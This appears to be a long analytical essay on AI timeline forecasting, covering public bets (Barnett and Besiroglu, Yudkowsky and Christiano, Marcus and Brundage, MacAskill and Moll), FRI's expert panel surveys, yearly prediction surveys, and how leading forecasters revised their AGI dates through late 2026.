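They offered even odds for the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, they offered to risk $1 to win $3. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

Some readers thought the odds didn't fit the dispute. Anyone taking the 2030 terms needed a 75% chance of winning, but the post had claimed only a little over 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely. His reply is reasonable for the mathematics and coding tests but weaker for the robot and the car, because an AI that could take over computer networks might still be unable to stack plates.

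Another reader objected that Helm-Burger's side could earn only 33% over almost eight years, while 5% annual interest would earn 46%. This would matter if the stakes had to stay in a locked account, but bettors who pay at the end can invest their money in the meantime.

Barnett soon regretted the terms. A few months later, a new model did far better on MATH, and Barnett downloaded the problems for the first time. He had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard they were, and now found that many needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, which was his break-even point.

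In March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, he conceded both bets. He hadn't strictly lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted it exceeded 80% in all 57 subjects. He thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

In his retrospective, Barnett found fault with almost every milestone. Random guessing scored 25% on MMLU, APPS accepted some incorrect programs, and spending on training would have passed $1 billion if it had followed its trend. Most people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla condition was less demanding than it sounded. The robot milestone was the only one he still considered a good choice. He was surprised that so few people had taken the bet. One reader wondered whether this showed what the forum's short-timeline members really believed, but Barnett thought most of them had not looked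 closely at the tests either.

### Reputation as the stake

After a long search for a disagreement, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credit rather than money on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Under the terms in *imo challenge bet with eliezer*, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if it happened, because he had given it twice Christiano's probability. If it didn't happen, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. An observer who had trusted them equally would favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 in the first case or Christiano by 1.1 to 1 in the second.

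Yudkowsky won in July 2025. Christiano accepted the result, though he acknowledged in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the deadline had been unclear. The two had at various times spoken of "the end of 2025" and of an AI built before that year's contest.

A factor of two is a modest difference, and several readers thought even that was too much for a question neither man had spent more than a few hours on. Christiano had said that he had no experience in this field and no trend to extrapolate. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition warned that luck also mattered, because a year with several geometry problems or standard types of equations could favor a machine.

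Kokotajlo and Erdil proposed a test in which AI would have to replace the engineers Kokotajlo needs for his experiments. This test also used their forecasts as the stake, but it left a gap between Kokotajlo's four years and Erdil's 15. If AI first replaced the engineers in year eight, Kokotajlo would already have moved toward Erdil's view after four years, even though AI had succeeded much sooner than Erdil expected. They proposed the test after their November 2023 dialogue, so the four years won't end before late 2027.

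### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has often challenged optimists to bet. In 2022 he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a wager on AGI, described in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk later predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus made another offer in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor wanted to raise it to $10 million.

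On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

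The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must also do at least one of three much harder ones: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay or making Nobel-caliber discoveries. As one reader pointed out, most people could do none of these. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI can do most office jobs by 2027.

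Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. Marcus and Brundage cautioned against inferring Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

They tried to prevent disputes over the wording by giving a panel of judges wide discretion and setting a rough spending limit for each task of $1 million of computing plus ten weeks of one person's work. They still had to revise the terms. One task was to turn any mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. After a mathematician objected, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within easy reach of them, and required success on 20 out of 20 papers.

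### Bets on the economy

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll used the social network X to propose a bet on explosive economic growth, and within two days he had agreed on terms with the philosopher William MacAskill. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. MacAskill's side wins if, at any time before the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's.

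FRI had asked its participants about world growth in almost the same words, but with a deadline of 2070. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the bet's safeguards. Comparing output with its previous peak means a rebound from a recession won't count. The population figure includes only humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as people. The stakes rise with consumer prices.

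The document gives the implied probability as 20%, but this assumes money keeps its value. If a dollar after such growth is worth a quarter of what it is today, MacAskill's side needs a 50% chance of winning to break even. If MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 will go to a charity working on the dangers of AI, which may no longer be the best use of money by then. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations, and they haven't yet chosen an arbiter for disputes.

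Holden Karnofsky and Caplan's bet runs until the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to pay $5,000 if world output quadruples or halves from its 2024 level, and otherwise receives $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of about 7.2% a year. Including a collapse lets Karnofsky bet that AI will have enormous effects without predicting whether they will be good, though he might find it hard to collect or spend the $5,000 after a collapse. Caplan will judge the outcome and has agreed to count goods that AI systems make for their own purposes.

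DeBoer's proposed bet with Alexander was harder to win than it looked, because every condition on a list had to hold on 14 February 2029. Most were generous, allowing unemployment to rise to 18% and output to grow by 35% in three years, or more than 10% a year. But deBoer would lose if any occupational category in the official statistics lost half its jobs. The LessWrong user zeshen agreed with him on everything else, but noted that some categories are small enough for this to happen by itself. If ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 60%. That February, traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance of winning under his original terms, which the two hadn't agreed on.

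Smaller bets cover other parts of the dispute. In 2025, Grilo bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that American unemployment would be below 8% in 2027. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if AI companies' revenue collapsed by the end of 2026. That bettor can no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic have earned far more than the agreed thresholds.

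### Where the bets stand

| Short-timeline side | Opponent | Wins if | Stakes | Chance needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Christiano | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Credit only | | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by 2026 | $500 against $500 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by 2030 | $1,500 against $500 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
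| Brundage | Marcus | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| AI Futures Project | Diego Basch | Superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | $100 against $100 | 50% | Open |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | 15% growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% | Open |
| Karnofsky | Caplan | Output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% | Open |

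The "chance needed" assumes that money keeps its value. A much older bet is also still open. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Other forecasters have borrowed the bet's rules, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* recommended them as one way to define a demanding test.

The bet with Basch came from an open invitation to skeptics in 2025. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project complained that most of the offers it received were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Ten bets on that question would provide little more information than one, so the team asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if the explosion happened. It had also bet Jan Kulveit that "AI 2027" would prove at least as accurate as a scenario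 Kokotajlo had written in 2021. The project stood to win $800 or lose $100, yet the post's writer thought the project was giving money away.

Some people have staked far more on short timelines through their careers than through public bets. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and apologized for the small amount. The engineer had left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, and called the lost income a bet against the universe.

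### Whether losing changed anyone's forecast

Barnett's forecast changed a lot, mostly before he conceded. His median date for AI that would "radically transform the human condition" moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that does very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. On the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he blamed both overly long timelines and badly chosen milestones.

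A reader argued that losing the bet early should have moved Barnett further toward 2025 to 2029, since the bet was meant to test the claim that AI might become extremely dangerous in those years. Barnett disagreed. He was more impressed by current AI than before, but still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay its effects on the world. He thought the mid-2030s were the most likely time for AI to transform the world, but his median estimate was later because many things could cause delays.

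His reply is consistent with what he wrote when he made the bet, that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. But it also shows a weakness of betting on early milestones. Early milestones make money a workable stake, but the loser can concede and still reasonably believe that AGI is far away.

Christiano dealt with this by saying in early 2022 how he would change his forecasts. If AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Because he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold, to be consistent he had to lower the 2040 probability only to about 23.7% if it never did.

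He added that if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would move in the same direction but by less. In 2025, the winning systems all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. By his rule, the gold medal should therefore have raised his estimate above 25%, but not all the way to 40%.

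## Panels that forecast repeatedly without a debate

Barnett conceded his bet on AI milestones because of what new models could do, without an opponent having to persuade him. Researchers can see how far new evidence moves whole groups by asking the same people the same question some months apart, with no debate in between. The change in their answers gives a rough baseline for judging what the debates achieved.

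### Who is on the panel

FRI launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. FRI calls the surveys monthly, though the first eight took about eleven months. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts, but no opponent replies.

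Profession explained very little of the disagreement. FRI made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did.

Murphy and colleagues also found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Even if a debate brought every expert to the same forecast, about half of the variation would therefore remain.

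### What changed in nine months

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. Panelists divided their probabilities among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. FRI repeated the question in its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

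| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who answered both times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change just because different people are giving it.

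The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any debate. In the 2022 tournament, the gap on AI risk had narrowed only because the experts became less worried. On the panel, both groups moved up, and the superforecasters moved further. In 2025 the largest share of superforecasters (38%) considered "technology of the decade" the most likely outcome, but by 2026 the largest share (43%) chose "technology of the century".

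These movements are still small. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If those shares refer to the 264, about 40 people moved up by more than a point and 29 moved down by that much. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time.

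*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. Two answers from each person aren't enough to do this well. FRI could measure the noise by asking some panelists the same question again after a week, when little about AI would have changed.

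The question is also only indirectly about timelines. Someone could choose a higher level because they expect AGI sooner, or because they expect the same AI to have larger effects.

### The 2050 and 2047 dates

In the eighth survey, FRI asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened.

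The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), so their unconditional median would be around 2057. The superforecasters' unconditional median would also be later than 2047.

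By this measure, the typical expert on the panel expects a longer wait than Erdil and Besiroglu did on Patel's podcast. Some of the difference may be because FRI's milestone requires AI to do well in *every* occupation, while Erdil and Besiroglu were forecasting the automation of remote work.

The superforecasters' earlier date is also surprising, because in 2022 their forecasts were much later than the AI experts'. They again gave an earlier date than the experts when FRI asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

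The experts' answers about those tasks are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or 1.2 doublings in eight months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' date of 2030 allows at least three years for it. Either they expected progress to slow down sharply, or they had not compared their two answers. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes, close to the experts' figure for the end of the year.

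### A forecast of votes presented as a probability

In the first survey, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality, and used the figure as evidence that most experts reject the short timelines of AI company leaders.

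Readers noticed that FRI had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The predicted percentage for a scenario isn't its probability, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their expected vote share for "rapid" is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), although the most likely share is 10%. Someone who misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress would answer 20%. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it this way.

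FRI accepted the objection and corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of its researchers explained that FRI asked about panelists' votes because it wanted a question it could score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the votes. The researchers also maintained that the mistake had no large effect on their results, because several other questions supported each main finding.

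That defense is reasonable for the report as a whole, but we can't tell from the correction which question each panelist had in mind, so the 23% is poor evidence about timelines. FRI's 2026 question about AGI largely avoids this problem because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree. The answer still depends partly on how readily panelists expect their colleagues to recognize AGI.

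Some readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. FRI's researcher replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that other people had told them AI was already at that level.

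### The pilot on faster AI research

Whether AI will greatly speed up AI research was a crux in nearly every debate about timelines. In 2025, METR and FRI asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about this. METR's account doesn't mention the participants discussing their answers with each other.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. A model that uses twice as much computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would mean progress at least three times as fast.

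| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI could outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the gap between the medians would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, far more than FRI had expected from the best shared crux of 2023. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from the superforecasters, who would multiply their odds by about 2.5. The experts' median would hardly change, which is surprising if they regard automated research as the likely cause of an acceleration. In a group of eight, though, the median can stay the same even when individual forecasts change a lot.

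Both groups would have learned little from a high score on METR's existing benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many members already expected AI to score that high by 2027.

The two groups remained far apart on whether faster progress would cause extreme events, which included global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. They still disagreed when told to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration had disagreed in much the same way.

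METR warned that the results were only suggestive. Some forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, and the experts were not typical AI researchers. All had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and only five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later asked the full panel about AI-driven research in its fourth survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

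### The yearly surveys for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts let people check their views sooner. The website AI Digest invited anyone to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through social media and a newsletter. Their median year for AI that does everything better and more cheaply than human workers was 2030, two decades before the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

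| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
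| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall, though they underestimated the hacking score by 20 points. They greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue rate was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the newer figure, still well below the actual result.

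In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland drew the "naive" conclusion that AI was roughly on track for human-level ability in 2030, since forecasters with that median had been right about benchmarks. But forecasters who expected it later had done slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. As Epoch AI notes, people with long timelines may also expect rapid progress on benchmarks, so the 2025 results don't show which group is right about AGI.

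While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath when the previous record was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that later respondents were generally more bullish. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10 points above. The announcement seems to have moved the median by about 40 points, more than any debate moved any group.

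Two things weaken that comparison. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so some of the change may come from who took part. A new test score should also change forecasts of next year's score on the same test much more than forecasts of AGI decades away. The later respondents also forecast too high. They had relied on OpenAI's own figure for o3, but Epoch's highest measurement was only 18.7%.

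AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. It closed on 25 January, and the final results will not be known until the end of the year. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of her January forecasts, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, already looked too cautious by early March.

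### Setting the panels beside the debates

FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration had no control group, and FRI's panel can't serve as one. FRI chose the debaters for their disagreement and the panelists for their range of professions. Nine months passed between the panelists' two answers about AI's effect on society, compared with eight weeks for the debaters. The questions also differed, and a fifth of a level on Silver's scale can't be converted into percentage points of risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show that waiting for evidence works better than arguing.

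The panel shows that two groups can move closer together without an organized debate. So when participants in a debate converge, its organizers can't assume that the arguments caused it. Panelists may also have argued about AI with colleagues or listened to the podcasts between forecasts, so evidence alone may not explain their movement either.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked superforecasters and experts about a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It found that their forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range after they learned the trial's results and saw each other's forecasts. Because they received both together, the study doesn't show which mattered more.

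FRI could separate them by choosing half of its panel at random, pairing those people with opponents for a few weeks, and then asking everyone the same questions again. The panel's ninth survey could serve as the first round. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions that this survey asked about global catastrophes, a subject close to the one the 2023 debaters argued about.

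## How the debaters' own forecasts changed afterwards

FRI's panelists changed their forecasts without an organized debate, whereas the three people in Habryka's dialogue did debate. Since November 2023, each of the three has explained how and why their forecast changed.

| Median date given in | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027 | 2036 | 2063 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | about 2031 | 2055 |
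| April 2025 | somewhat after 2027 | | 2045 |
| Late 2025 | 2030 | early 2030s | |
| November 2026 | around the end of 2027 | | |

Erdil kept forecasting the original milestone, the automation of remote work, or something very close to it. In early 2025 Kokotajlo gave a forecast for AGI, that November for strong AGI, and a year later for AI able to automate all white-collar work.

Cotra's 2031 is inferred from her statement in early 2025 that her timelines were about the same as Ryan Greenblatt's, or slightly longer. Greenblatt's were the geometric mean of her 13 years and Kokotajlo's four, which is √(13 × 4), or about seven years from the dialogue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, apparently recorded in late 2025, she expected AI to be better than any human expert at every task done from a computer "probably in the early 2030s".

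Changes in Barnett's and Besiroglu's forecasts are harder to track. Besiroglu gave only one date, around 2040 for remote work, and Barnett's dates were for different milestones, so they don't show how his forecast for any one milestone changed.

### What had moved them by early 2025

Erdil said he cut ten years from his forecast mainly because of revenue. AI was earning money, and getting better at mathematics, two or three times as fast as he had expected. He didn't shorten his whole forecast by the same factor because progress on agency and on keeping track of long tasks was still roughly "on trend". Dividing his 40 years by three would have given about 13, Cotra's forecast in 2023, while dividing by two gives 20, the figure he published that April.

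Kokotajlo's views had hardly changed, because he had been wrong in both directions. AI agents had improved faster than he expected on research-engineering tests, but companies had released big new models more slowly. He had thought that simply training on more data would stop bringing worthwhile gains at around the level of GPT-6, and this seemed to be happening already.

Cotra had the best-documented reason for changing her forecast. Around the time of the dialogue she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master these in two to three years, as had happened with the MATH problems. By early 2025 they seemed on course to do it in 12 to 18 months. One reader objected that on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the models then tested had solved almost none of the tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Another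 replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that ordinary specialists would need longer. By the end of 2025 the best score on Cybench was 82%, so Cotra had read the trend correctly.

She had overestimated progress in everyday use, though, expecting a personal assistant that had not appeared. She said that if it had, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

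### Kokotajlo's forecast moves later, then earlier

Many readers read the title "AI 2027" as a forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and Alexander's team added a note saying that when they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. By the time of the note, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had moved to 2030. His median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029.

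*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

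The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again. It also added two ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo's method now included the evidence that had influenced Erdil most.

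In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world without the AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected such an AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

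### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Their largest single reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR used an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as many.

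METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in the speed of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the increase was 1.5 to 2.8 times, but different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An increase of 1.1 times would mean AI was speeding up progress by only about 8%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In 2023 nobody could check the impressions Kokotajlo had formed inside OpenAI. By 2026 METR, an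 independent evaluator, had been allowed to see a developer's internal evidence, but other forecasters still had to rely on its judgment.

Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the team's forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. A result that unlikely should raise some doubt about the measurement as well as the model, especially since the measurement has such a wide range.

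Lifland and colleagues instead kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, then looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in the rest. The median was February 2027, only three months away. When they also required AI's contribution to have been just 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining futures had slower growth than most of those that matched only the November estimate. Their simpler methods extended recent trends in a straight line or a curve and gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those methods agree fairly well, but several depend on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations.

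The team's finding that AI's contribution was five months ahead of "AI 2027" covers only how much AI was speeding up AI research. The summer estimate, which put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, averaged many predictions about the world, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If the speedup in AI research continues, the other measures should eventually advance faster too.

The report also affected other debaters. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists new forecasts from Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano now thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months; in 2021 he had argued that years of visible economic change would come first. Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025 he had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, though that is a different milestone.

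Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. Barnett had made a similar complaint about Erdil's gradual revisions. Mowshowitz's criticism is partly justified, because Lifland's team made its largest change of the year after a report that mostly matched what the companies had said.

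### What time horizons can and can't show

Forecasters on both sides have cited METR's time horizons for years. The newest ones appeared on 20 November, ten days after Lifland's forecast, so they did not influence it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the record time horizon at 27 hours.

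Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to score predictions about this measure. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this was much too low. A new model had reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she now guessed more than 100 hours. By November the record was 27 hours, close to her January forecast, but neither forecast can be scored fairly against it. METR had moved to harder tasks because models had nearly mastered the old set, and her second forecast was for tasks like the old ones.

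The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The latest record could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

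Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, AI's recent doublings required more improvement than some of its earlier ones, which supports the short-timeline side.

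It is much less clear how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in August that there might be no such number. Cotra thought the measure might stop making sense at a few weeks, because people normally split longer projects into parts. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size by dividing the work among copies of itself. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because everyone on a project benefits from understanding the whole project, but it might work for a surprising number of software projects.

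METR's newest tests also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Scoring the statements from 2023

| Expectation in 2023 | By December 2026 | Verdict |
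|---|---|---|
| Erdil: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in about five years | AI reached it in 20 months | Capability came sooner |
| Cotra: agents master new tests of a few hours' work in two to three years | On course in early 2025 to take about half as long | Capability came sooner |
| Erdil: an AI lab might earn $30 billion a year in ten years | Anthropic earned $17 billion in one quarter, within three years | Revenue came sooner |
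| Cotra: a reliable assistant for flights and simple shopping by early 2025 | Nothing she wanted to use by then | Everyday use came later |
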